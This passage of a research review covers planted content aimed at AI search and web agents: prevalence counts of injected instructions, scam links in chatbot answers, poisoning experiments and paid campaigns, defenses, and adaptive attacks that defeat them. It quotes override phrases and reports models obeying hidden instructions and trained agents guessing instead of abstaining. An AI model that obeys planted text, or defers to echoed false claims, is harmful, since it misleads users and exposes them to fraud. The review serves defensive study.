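Most of the attack rates so far come from tests in which researchers planted the content themselves, so they don't measure how often agents run into lures that other people planted. That frequency depends on how much planted content exists and how often AI systems use it, and the damage depends on what people then do with the answers. Researchers have counted one kind of planted content, instructions aimed at AI systems, and have measured how often chatbots link to bad pages for a few kinds of question. None of the studies below measured how many people came to harm.

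### Instructions on a billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for planted instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and two reviewers then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The researchers found another 3,312 through two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

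The table shows what all 15,387 instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose. A host is roughly a single website.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
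| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only the promotional instructions, about a tenth of the total, are clearly meant to draw an agent towards something the planter wants. There are also far fewer planters than instructions. For example, 542 of the instructions were demands that AI systems cite a certain source, and all came from two hosts.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81% of the instructions. Another 18% came from people who supply content, such as job postings, to a platform, and 2% came from users' comments. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors, and half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page.

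Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarize 100 of the pages, each supplied in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open-weight models did so in 8% of runs when given only the page's plain text, while closed models such as GPT did so in five of 800 runs across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden.

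Some of the low rates have little to do with the models' good judgment. When models were given the page's full code, 20% of runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. Some plain-text runs probably contained no instruction, since converting a page to plain text drops its headers. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

The count is a lower bound because the search covered only known phrases, mostly in English. The search also can't find evidence manipulation, which worked better than instructions in most of the experiments described earlier. The number of instructions may have grown since the crawl. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

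### Scam shops and phishing pages in chatbot answers

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a Podqi study of how often chatbots include risky sites in shopping advice. Podqi collected 6,795 answers about 151 brands from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in two rounds in September 2026. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of the answers. More than half of those answers, or about one in 20 overall, recommended the risky site.

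The rate rose to 16% for questions about international shipping and regional sites. Risky links were about twice as common for small brands as for well-known ones. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its products were genuine.

Some of these sites weren't lures. Podqi also counted abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a scammer takes one over, and the chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. A chatbot can also get an unfamiliar brand wrong when no one has planted false information about it. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the marketing software company Ahrefs asked about an invented brand called Xarumei, and Perplexity failed about 40% of the early questions, partly because it confused the brand with Xiaomi.

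Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting only links to live sites under an attacker's control. In June 2026, the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of some of the largest banks and retailers. Links to attacker-controlled sites appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of 20,706 links. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. When asked for the official Kohl's website, an AI search tool recommended a fake shop.

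Netcraft's 2025 research found that 34% of the sites chatbots named for a brand weren't controlled by that brand, but the main danger then was made-up or unused addresses that a scammer might later register. By 2026, the chatbots were finding working phishing sites through web search. Netcraft takes this as evidence that scammers are using generative engine optimization (GEO). That is plausible, but the phishing pages might simply have ranked well in ordinary search. Podqi and Netcraft both sell protection against fake sites, so they have a commercial interest in showing the problem is serious.

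### Planting something to see what happens

Another way to measure uptake is to publish something harmless and see whether it appears in AI answers. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI search services this way, four serving mainly the English-language web and six the Chinese-language web. They identified the sites each service cited most often, then posted articles on nine of the platforms that let the public publish, including Medium, YouTube and Zhihu. The articles contained distinctive invented phrases and figures so that the researchers could recognize them in an answer.

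Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited an article about an invented concept. Only three cited the articles about an invented product, and only three cited those that took a position on an already widely discussed subject. Over the week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its invented details.

Other invented topics generally did better than the product. The researchers tried ten more, on subjects such as food, places and entertainment, with three posts for each. Nine appeared in answers from at least one service, and a typical topic reached about half of the services. Of the 2,100 answers in this round, 32% cited a planted post and 29% repeated an invented detail.

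The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, a single article on a frequently cited platform showed up before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts, and the researchers' own WordPress site still had no citations a week after they published 40 posts there.

A personal website can be enough, though. According to Netcraft, the BBC journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating title for himself in February 2026 used only one page on his own site. He had an advantage over the WordPress test because nobody else had written about hot-dog eating by technology journalists, and his site may also have already had some standing with search engines.

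*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these factors. The researchers published one page for each of 56 data voids, which are subjects on which little or no reliable material exists, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page turned up in 31% of all conditions, and in 42% of those where it was on an established site or a new one the researchers had submitted to search engines. Skeptical questions reduced this only slightly. The models attached a warning to 27% of the planted content they cited or used.

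| Study | Questions about | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft | Login pages of large brands | Answers with a live malicious link | 1.7% |
| Podqi, via Antipov | Where to buy 151 brands | Answers with a risky site | 9% |
| Guerra and colleagues | 56 data voids | Conditions in which the planted page appeared | 31% |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten more invented topics | Answers that cited a planted post | 32% |

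The rates in the last two rows are higher partly because the researchers asked directly about what they had planted. In real life, someone has to give people a reason to ask. For example, a scammer might praise an invented supplement in a parents' forum and urge everyone to look it up. Guerra and colleagues assume that people have already been persuaded to ask, so their figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users see planted content.

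The newest models may be harder to fool. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl, which placed an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in at least 94% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left the company out and said it couldn't verify it.

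### Campaigns for hire

Planting content doesn't take much skill or money. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a research technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes of confirming the payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, the AI search service Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

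Governments pay for this too, on a larger scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. The Guardian had reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The volume of text is evidence of what the sponsors hoped for, but not that any chatbot's answers changed.

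### The dispute over the Pravda network

The same uncertainty underlies a dispute about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin content. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, argues that the network shapes chatbots' answers by flooding the web with articles. Alyukov and colleagues, whose study Guerra and colleagues cite, instead argue that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mainly when they find little else on a subject, a gap known as a data void.

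The planting experiments support the data-void explanation more than the flooding one, because the widely discussed subject was much harder to influence than the invented concept. If flooding were enough, chatbots should repeat the network's claims even on subjects that many reliable outlets cover. Publishing more articles did help somewhat. When Liu and colleagues published 20 articles about an invented topic, they got 5.3 times as many citations as for a similar topic with one article. But those topics had no competition from honest pages, so this result doesn't show that volume can overcome good coverage.

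The two explanations overlap, since a network that publishes on thousands of minor subjects will be the only source for some of them. These experiments also tested only what chatbots find by searching. Text that a company later uses to train a model could have an effect that no search experiment would detect, the outcome that worries Columbia Journalism Review.

The dispute matters for choosing a remedy. Blocking the network would help under either explanation, but if data voids are the main problem, someone else could fill the same gaps. In that case, reliable outlets would need to publish something on those subjects, even if only a short page saying that a rumor is false.

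Scammers also use data voids. The British retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website once Next had absorbed it, but people kept looking for one. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned Russell & Bromley shops among ChatGPT's shopping results, some offering discounts of up to 80%.

### From a bad link to a loss

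The cloned shops took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details, so people who followed the links were at risk. But Podqi used prepared questions, and neither its results nor Netcraft's figures show how many people clicked on a risky link or lost money.

An invented example shows why this gap matters. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for their bank's login page, and 1.7% of the answers contain a malicious link. If one in ten of those who receive the link clicks it, and one in ten of those who click enters a password, 170 people give away their details. If both rates are one in a hundred, about two people do. A reliable estimate would need click data from the AI companies or fraud reports that record how victims found the site. Agents that buy things themselves could make the problem worse, because a person would no longer have the chance to notice an odd web address.

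### Decoys against unwanted bots

Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were defensive. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away, but AI agents don't always comply. Some owners therefore plant instructions such as "Do not train on this content". Others tell any AI system that reads the page to return random numbers.

The evidence suggests that planting instructions is a poor way to control bots, since models rarely obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues describe the instructions as a source of friction and disruption. The instructions can also affect agents they weren't meant for, because an instruction to produce garbage applies equally to a scraper and to an agent comparing boots for a customer.

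Detection is a more promising use. Of the instructions meant to expose bots, 2,499 were challenges to include a certain word or phrase in a response, for instance when filling in a form, and 598 were honeypots, meant to get an AI to do something revealing, such as contacting a particular address. Suppose an employer hides a challenge in a job application form that calls for an unusual word. Human applicants never see it, so an application that contains the word almost certainly came from a bot. The trap can therefore be useful even if few bots fall for it, but the employer can infer almost nothing from an application without the word. The 1.6% rate comes from summarizing pages, and agents that fill in forms may behave differently.

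AI Labyrinth, a tool from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, uses hidden links instead of instructions to lead crawlers that ignore a site's rules into a maze of AI-generated pages. This wastes the crawlers' time and helps identify them, because human visitors have no reason to follow the links. A crawler that judged pages before following their links could avoid much of the maze.

Defenders also set decoys for AI agents that try to break into computer systems. AgentSnare, mentioned earlier, learned from simulated break-ins, so it is weak evidence about real intruders. An attacker who knows about decoys can tell an agent to look out for them, although checking for them would slow the agent down.

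### What search and AI companies have changed

Google's spam policy now covers its AI answers, but such a policy is hard to enforce against paid campaigns. Liu and colleagues point out that a company can't tell from a single page who paid for it, so the company would need other clues, such as accounts that suddenly change subject or near-identical posts that appear on several sites at once.

OpenAI also removed the cloned shops from its search index after Ask Silver's findings, according to TechSpot. Google and OpenAI responded to the Podqi study by saying they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate. Antipov reports that the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds. The drop could reflect fixes by the companies,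 but two rounds in one month are too few to rule out ordinary changes in search results.

Guerra and colleagues reported a different weakness to OpenAI. ChatGPT's interface showed the detailed search queries it was running, which would help someone plant lures that match them.

AI services may keep citing a planted page after it is taken down. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days and kept asking the same questions. Doubao was still citing the deleted articles four days later, and several other services cited them occasionally, probably from stored copies.

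## Which filters, checks and system designs stop lures, and what do they cost?

An agent's operator can add defenses at several points between a web page and the agent's final action without retraining the language model. Each defense relies on an assumption about what lures look like or how many there are, and fails when a planter breaks that assumption. Defenses also usually require extra model calls or make the agent stop using some legitimate pages. For instance, blocking user-generated content removes genuine comments along with planted ones.

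### Scoring sources

Retrieval by embedding doesn't account for who wrote a passage or whether anyone else relies on it. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds an authority score for systems that read reports about hackers and malware, where a planted report may be the only one on a new threat. The score adapts PageRank, Google's early ranking method, in which a page gains authority from the pages that link to it.

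Security reports rarely link to one another, so a language model reads pairs of documents on similar subjects and rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older. This rating becomes the weight w of a link from the newer document to the older. In a collection of n documents, the authority of document i is

α(i) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ [w(j, i) / W(j)] × α(j)

where the sum runs over the documents j that link to i, and W(j) is the total weight of j's outgoing links. The software then lowers the scores of old documents and raises those of authors whose earlier work scored well. To answer a question, it retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the most authority.

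The scores raised accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases on questions with one to five planted documents each. In a smaller test, planted passages claimed that the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear was Chinese. The highest-scoring planted passage got 0.31, a Wikipedia passage got 0.92, and the model answered correctly. In another test, an attacker's blog post vouched for a web domain that the attacker planned to use for malware. The model called the domain benign without the scores but said it didn't know when it had them.

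The first honest report of a new threat would also get a low score, as would a new boot shop that nobody has reviewed. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scores. Suppose an attacker who does know adds one document to a collection, then ten follow-ups that continue only that document, bringing the collection to 100. Each follow-up has an authority of 0.0015 and passes on 85% of it, so the first document's authority rises from 0.0015 to 0.01425, which is above average. Early web spammers used rings of linked sites in the same way.

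Other ranking defenses compare the retrieved documents with one another. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, one called GRADA reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy.

### Detecting and marking suspicious text

The next defenses examine the text itself. Injection detectors look for commands aimed at an AI, and perplexity filters look for garbled wording. Both can work well on the lures they were built for, but injection detectors miss lures that contain no commands, as Luo and colleagues found with agenda seeding.

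Operators can also leave retrieved text in place and mark it. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, does this by, for example, putting a special character between the words so that the model can tell the text apart from the user's instructions. It is meant for injected instructions and does little against dark patterns. *Before Acting, Change the State* tested it on shopping, news, music and health sites. The share of runs in which a dark pattern worked fell from 29.5% to 26.1% when one pattern was present, but rose from 54.4% to 58.8% when there were several.

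Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop false evidence from misleading an agent. Even if no text on a web page could change the agent's task, an agent asked which shop sells genuine boots would still have to base its answer on the content of the pages. A claim that a fake shop is the official stockist is part of that content, so the agent is doing what the user asked when it takes the claim into account.

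### Detecting persuasion

Some newer detectors look for text that tries to persuade the model rather than command it. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, had a language model score each product listing on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. The system flags a listing that scores at least 0.8 on any device. It moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the device responsible so that sellers can appeal.

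The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks made with CORE, Jin and colleagues' method for promoting products. In one attack, a fake customer review that criticized rivals by name moved an engine hose from tenth place to first. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the attacks written as arguments and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. A perplexity filter caught 3% to 5% of the attacks, and a general safety classifier caught almost none.

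The alternative is to paraphrase or shorten every listing before the model ranks it. On a subset of the attacks, this blocked about as many successful promotions as SCI-Defense. But it pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, while SCI-Defense pushed out only 0.6%.

A 1.2% false positive rate can be a problem when few sellers cheat. If one listing in 100 contains such an attack and the system catches 93% of those, more than half of the listings it flags will be honest. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that strict filters may penalize small publishers for legitimately describing their products.

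The detection rate also partly reflects the length of the attacks. A filter that checked only length caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews. When the researchers cut the attacks to the length of an honest listing, the attacked product reached the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, and SCI-Defense barely lowered that rate, to between 15% and 19%. Among attacks that don't argue, the system caught 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but only 3% of those with invented statistics and 1% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product.

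The tests used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the attacks, rank the products and detect the manipulation, which may have made detection easier. One researcher is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the system.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the planter changes a page's presentation but keeps its facts. Each of the paper's 616 test cases had nine ordinary pages and one rewritten by a GEO method. Its defense, GEO Defender, has two stages. First, a small add-on adjusts the ranking model to favor the original page, or another honest one, over the rewritten version. Second, the answering model gets written guidance on which sources to use, which a language model compiled from earlier successes and failures.

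Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the defense cut the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%. A plain warning about manipulated sources lowered it only to 47.0%. Building the defense took 36 examples, and it also worked on four GEO methods that weren't among them. On average, the models didn't use ordinary pages any less. On GPT-5.5, each stage of the defense alone lowered use of the rewritten page to about 10%, but the guidance alone also made the model use noticeably fewer ordinary pages.

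This result may not be good for users. The rewritten pages were as accurate as the originals, so the defense taught the system to avoid sources with correct information. An honest boot shop that hired somebody to polish its website could disappear from the answers. That would count as a success in the experiment, because its measure of honest pages includes only pages that nobody had rewritten. The experiment also doesn't show whether GEO Defender would catch a false claim in plain prose.

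### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG limits how much influence any one passage can have, so it doesn't need to recognize lures. Xiang, Wu and colleagues designed it so that they could prove, for some questions, that a small number of planted passages cannot produce a wrong answer (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024).

The simplest version handles multiple-choice questions. The system retrieves ten passages, has the model answer from each one separately, and takes the most common answer. Each planted passage adds only one vote, whatever it contains. If the leading answer among the honest passages beats the runner-up by more votes than there are planted passages, they can't change the result.

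| Votes from honest passages | Planted votes | Result | Is the honest lead larger than the number of planted votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for the real shop | 3 for the fake shop | The real shop wins 7–3 | Yes (7 > 3) |
| 4 for the real shop | 6 for the fake shop | The fake shop wins 6–4 | No (4 < 6) |
| 5 for the real shop, 2 for another shop | 3 for the other shop | A 5–5 tie | No (3 = 3) |

In the last row, three planted votes are enough because the planter chooses a wrong answer that some honest passages already support. Product recommendations are especially vulnerable to this. If seven honest reviewers split their votes among four boots, three planted votes may decide the winner.

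Free-form answers need more steps, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, or says "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. The software drops the "I don't know" answers and extracts keywords from the rest, counting each keyword once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers. The threshold is the smaller of α × n and β, where n is the number of remaining answers and α and β are settings.
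4. The model answers the question again from these keywords alone, without seeing any passage.

For short answers, α is set to 0.2 and β to 3, so with ten useful answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two. A name that appears in only one planted passage is dropped, but three planted passages could get a false name through to the last step. Blocking that name requires a higher threshold, which also removes more keywords from genuine passages.

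To certify a question, the software works out which keywords are sure to pass the threshold and which could pass only with the attacker's help. It then runs the last step on every combination of keywords the attacker could produce and records the worst answer. If that answer is correct, the result holds against any attacker who plants no more than the assumed number of passages, including one who knows exactly how the defense works.

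Using Mistral-7B with one planted passage among ten, the researchers certified 71% of multiple-choice questions and 38% of short-answer questions from one dataset. When they attacked the short-answer system with PoisonedRAG's method, the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Without an attack, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG.

The defense took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to run. It also made long answers worse, lowering Mistral's score for writing biographies from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which model is used, so a better model could raise the certified share.

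### Why the guarantee stops at one search

The certificate covers one set of passages in which only a small minority are planted. A research agent uses the answer from one search to write the next query, and nothing limits how many planted passages that query returns. If the agent searches for an invented metric such as the Transient Load Stability Index, every page that mentions it may come from the planter, in which case all ten votes would be planted.

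In principle, the guarantee could extend over several searches if planted passages were a minority in each one and the system certified every intermediate answer. But the share of certifiable results would fall quickly with each added search. If 71% of answers were certifiable at each search, and the searches were independent, a chain of five would be certifiable only 18% of the time (0.71⁵).

Answering from each passage separately also fails when no single passage contains the answer. For example, one page might name a boot's manufacturer and another list the manufacturer's official shops. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but the second question depends on the answer to the first.

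### Weighing votes and tracing their origin

A vote count treats ten passages by one author like ten passages by ten authors. Weighting each vote by the source's reliability could remedy this. If four honest passages each scored 0.9 and six planted ones each scored 0.3, the honest passages would win by 3.6 to 1.8. Jia and colleagues suggest combining their authority scores with defenses that examine content, but they haven't tested the combination.

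Attackers can target the weights themselves. ClaimTrust, a 2025 system that also spreads trust scores through a network of documents, allows negative links. Jia and colleagues found that this design could give a false claim high authority if it appeared among many true ones, and that attackers could use the negative links to downgrade legitimate documents.

Another remedy is to count passages that share an origin as one. If one person wrote all six planted passages, they would lose 4 to 1 to the four honest ones. Software could look for a common owner, account or original report, but a careful planter can hide all of these. TrustRAG (2025) uses a less direct clue, the similarity of the passages' embeddings, to find clusters of planted text. This is meant to help when there are too many planted passages for a vote to work.

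However, similarity is an unreliable sign of shared origin. Independent pages that correctly answer the same question also resemble one another, and a planter can have a language model write each page differently. The provenance tags that Luo and colleagues tested had a related weakness, since a second planted site could get around them.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Some system designs limit the damage a lure can do even if it fools the model. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other has no tools and extracts the values the plan needs from untrusted pages. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against rules. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an email address that came from a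 web page.

This type of protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so rewording an injected instruction won't get around it. But it makes agents less flexible. Somebody has to write the rules, and an agent that must plan before it reads can't easily follow up on what it finds, which is most of what a research agent does.

Permission limits also can't prevent wrong conclusions. An agent that ranks the wrong power station first in a report has taken no forbidden action. Limits partly protect shopping agents, because a rule can cap spending or require the user's approval. But if the user asks for the best place to buy boots, the agent has to find the shop on the web. A rule against paying shops found there would block the task, and a user who has to approve the purchase will probably rely on the agent's mistaken report.

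### Correcting the page before the agent acts

Dark patterns pose a different problem for permission rules, because the task often requires the harmful click. If a shop has added an unwanted warranty to the cart, the agent still needs to click the checkout button to buy the boots, so blocking that click would prevent both purchases.

*Before Acting, Change the State* introduces Veer, a defense that tries to fix the page before the agent acts. A language model predicts what each action would do and compares this with the user's original request. If the action would have an unauthorized effect, Veer works out what has to change on the page and what has to stay the same. It plans the clicks in advance, checks the page after each one, and then returns control to the agent. In the warranty example, it would remove the warranty, keep the boots and let the agent check out.

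The researchers tested Veer with GPT-5.6-Luna on the TrickyArena websites and on the deceptive shop from Shi and colleagues' study.

| Test | Dark pattern worked, no defense | Dark pattern worked, Veer | Completed safely, no defense | Completed safely, Veer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one pattern | 29.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several patterns | 54.4% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 67.6% |
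| Deceptive shop | 37.5% | 0.3% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

When the researchers changed Veer to only block harmful actions, without fixing the page, safe completion in the first test fell from 85.2% to 50.0%. In the deceptive shop, the agent safely completed 57.3% of tasks with Veer and 40.0% with no defence. These figures exclude tasks that had no specified safe way to finish, for example because the price changed at checkout.

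Veer needs extra model calls and can take up to eight browser actions in addition to the 15 or 30 allowed to the agent. It can only correct effects that show up on the page and conflict with the request. It would probably miss a false claim that one pair of boots is the most popular, since the user asked to buy boots. Both sets of test pages also existed before Veer, so nobody designed them to defeat it.

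### Old attack pages and new ones

A defense that does well on existing attack pages may fail on slightly different ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), using pop-ups on copies of ten websites. Older test pages stated the harmful task openly. The new pop-ups showed ordinary notices, such as one saying the user's session had expired, with a button that led to a fake login page, a permission request or a file download. The harmful address appeared in the page's code but not on the screen.

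In the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defense and the defense's responses to earlier attempts. It could revise the pop-up's wording and the page's background, and had up to ten tries per page. The table shows how often an agent that sees only screenshots, running on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, achieved the attacker's goal.

| Defense | Older pages | New pages | New pages adapted to the defense |
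|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, which classifies pages as harmful or harmless | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which checks the image and looks for phrases that urge action | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of careful reasoning in the prompt | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 67.3% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

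The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the figures for older pages come from 52 download pages and count only the agent's first click. The 0% for examples in the prompt is also partly luck, since some clicks landed inside the pop-up but missed the download button. But WARD-2B's change from 0% to 91.5% is too large for these problems to explain. The model had apparently learned to recognize openly harmful requests, and the new pages contained none.

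SnapGuard did best on the new pages before the attacking model adapted them, because the attack pages happened to look plain. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which has little to do with deception. Most of this protection disappeared once the attacking model could change the text and background.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on the new pages. It stopped every unadapted attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for an agent that also reads the page's code. DeAction also raised false alarms with the second agent, in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. A larger model might have ignored more of these pop-ups without any defense, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about the leading agents of December 2026.

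### Attackers who know the defense

An operator has to choose a defense before the attack arrives, and the attacker can then study that defense and try repeatedly. If a filter stops 96% of planted pages, an attacker who plants 50 independent variants has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer variants to reach the same odds.

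*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers who knew the defenses got past them using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human guidance. Many of these defenses had looked strong against fixed attacks, so a low success rate for such attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop attackers who adapt to it.

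Few of the defenses against false or persuasive content have been tested against attackers who know the defense and adapt to it. Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who ignores their scores, and Yu and colleagues tried only simple adaptations, such as shorter attacks. RobustRAG's certificate covers attackers who know the defense, but only if they control a small enough number of passages.

The table compares the defenses by type of lure. Where no experiment has tested a combination, the entry is an inference from how the defense works.

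| Defense | Injected instruction | One page with a false claim | Many planted pages that agree | Invented criterion | Dark pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source scoring | Helps if the source scores low | Helps if the source scores low | Helps until the planter builds authority | Helps if the source scores low | No effect |
| Instruction detection | Strong against plain commands | No effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
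| Marking untrusted text | Designed for this | No effect | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Persuasion detection | Not designed for this | Helps if the page argues openly | Helps if the pages argue openly | Probably weak | No effect |
| Separate answers and a vote | Strong if few passages are planted | Strong if honest passages agree | Fails once planted passages outnumber honest ones | Fails if only planted pages use the criterion | Not applicable |
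| Permission limits | Protect actions | Don't protect conclusions | Don't protect conclusions | Don't protect conclusions | Can cap the loss |
| Correcting the page (Veer) | Not designed for this | No effect | No effect | No effect | Strong on existing test pages |

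## Can training make agents less susceptible?

Unlike filters and permission rules, training changes the language model itself, so it could in principle teach an agent to resist lures that no filter detects. It has worked best against injected instructions, because in that case it is easy to show the model which response is wrong. Training against false claims has achieved less, and a standard way of training search agents can make them easier to mislead.

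### What an outcome reward teaches

Many search agents learn from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Search-R1, an open-source agent from 2025, learned this way to search a copy of Wikipedia. It earned one point if its answer exactly matched the reference answer and zero otherwise.

*EchoSpec*, published in November 2026, audited Search-R1, six other agents trained by reinforcement learning, and five models without such training. Each of its 1,114 questions takes more than one step to answer. One asks when the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered the publishing business. The agent has to find out that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst and then read the article on Hearst, which gives the year as 1887.

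The researchers added up to eight echoes of a false claim, in this case that the year was 1890. The echoes were paraphrases with no supporting evidence, and the Hearst article stayed where it was. Deference, the share of an agent's previously correct answers that switched to the false one, ranged from 58% to 73% with eight echoes. Larger models did no better, with deference of 61% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 63% for the 32-billion one.

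Training with outcome rewards usually made models defer to echoes more. Search-R1's recipe raised deference to eight echoes from 58.8% to 67.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.5% to 71.5% on Qwen2.5-3B, but lowered it slightly on Llama-3.1-8B, from 70.0% to 66.7%.

The effect on abstention was more consistent. The researchers deleted every passage they could find that supported the answer, so that the right response was to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training and on only 3% to 14% after 100 training steps. An outcome reward gives zero for both a refusal and a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Even before training, though, the model was a poor judge of when to abstain. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

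### How echoes hide the source

Each search returned three passages, and the agent could search up to four times. Eight echoes of a false answer can fill all three places, and an agent that has just read an answer tends to stop searching. With these echoes present, Search-R1's average fell from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9. Eight echoes of the true answer reduced the average by the same amount, so the agents were reacting to the presence of an answer, whether or not it was true.

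The researchers then separated the runs in which an agent found the primary source, such as the Hearst article, from those in which it didn't. On questions that three Qwen2.5-7B agents could answer without echoes, the agents found the source in 53–72% of runs with one echo and 20–31% with eight. Agents that found it deferred to eight echoes 25–34% of the time, no more than to a single echo, while agents that missed it deferred 70–85% of the time.

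This suggests that the main problem is finding the evidence, although the agents may have found the source mostly on easier questions. Forcing Search-R1 to search at least three times roughly doubled the share of all runs that found the source, from 14.0% to 29.5%. But deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%, partly because the agent often searched for the wrong thing. In one run, echoes named Tim Hanseroth as the writer of a song that his bandmate Phil had written. Search-R1 looked up Tim Hanseroth, confirmed that he was a songwriter, and gave his name.

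### Training on altered collections

*EchoSpec*'s training method tries to teach agents what to search for. It uses five altered versions of the document collection, each with a known right response:

| Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary source | The original answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | The original answer |
| Add echoes of the true claim | The original answer |
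| Edit the primary source to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Delete the evidence | Abstain |

The true and false echoes have the same wording except for the answer, so an agent has to check the source to do well. It can't rely on always trusting or always distrusting repeated claims.

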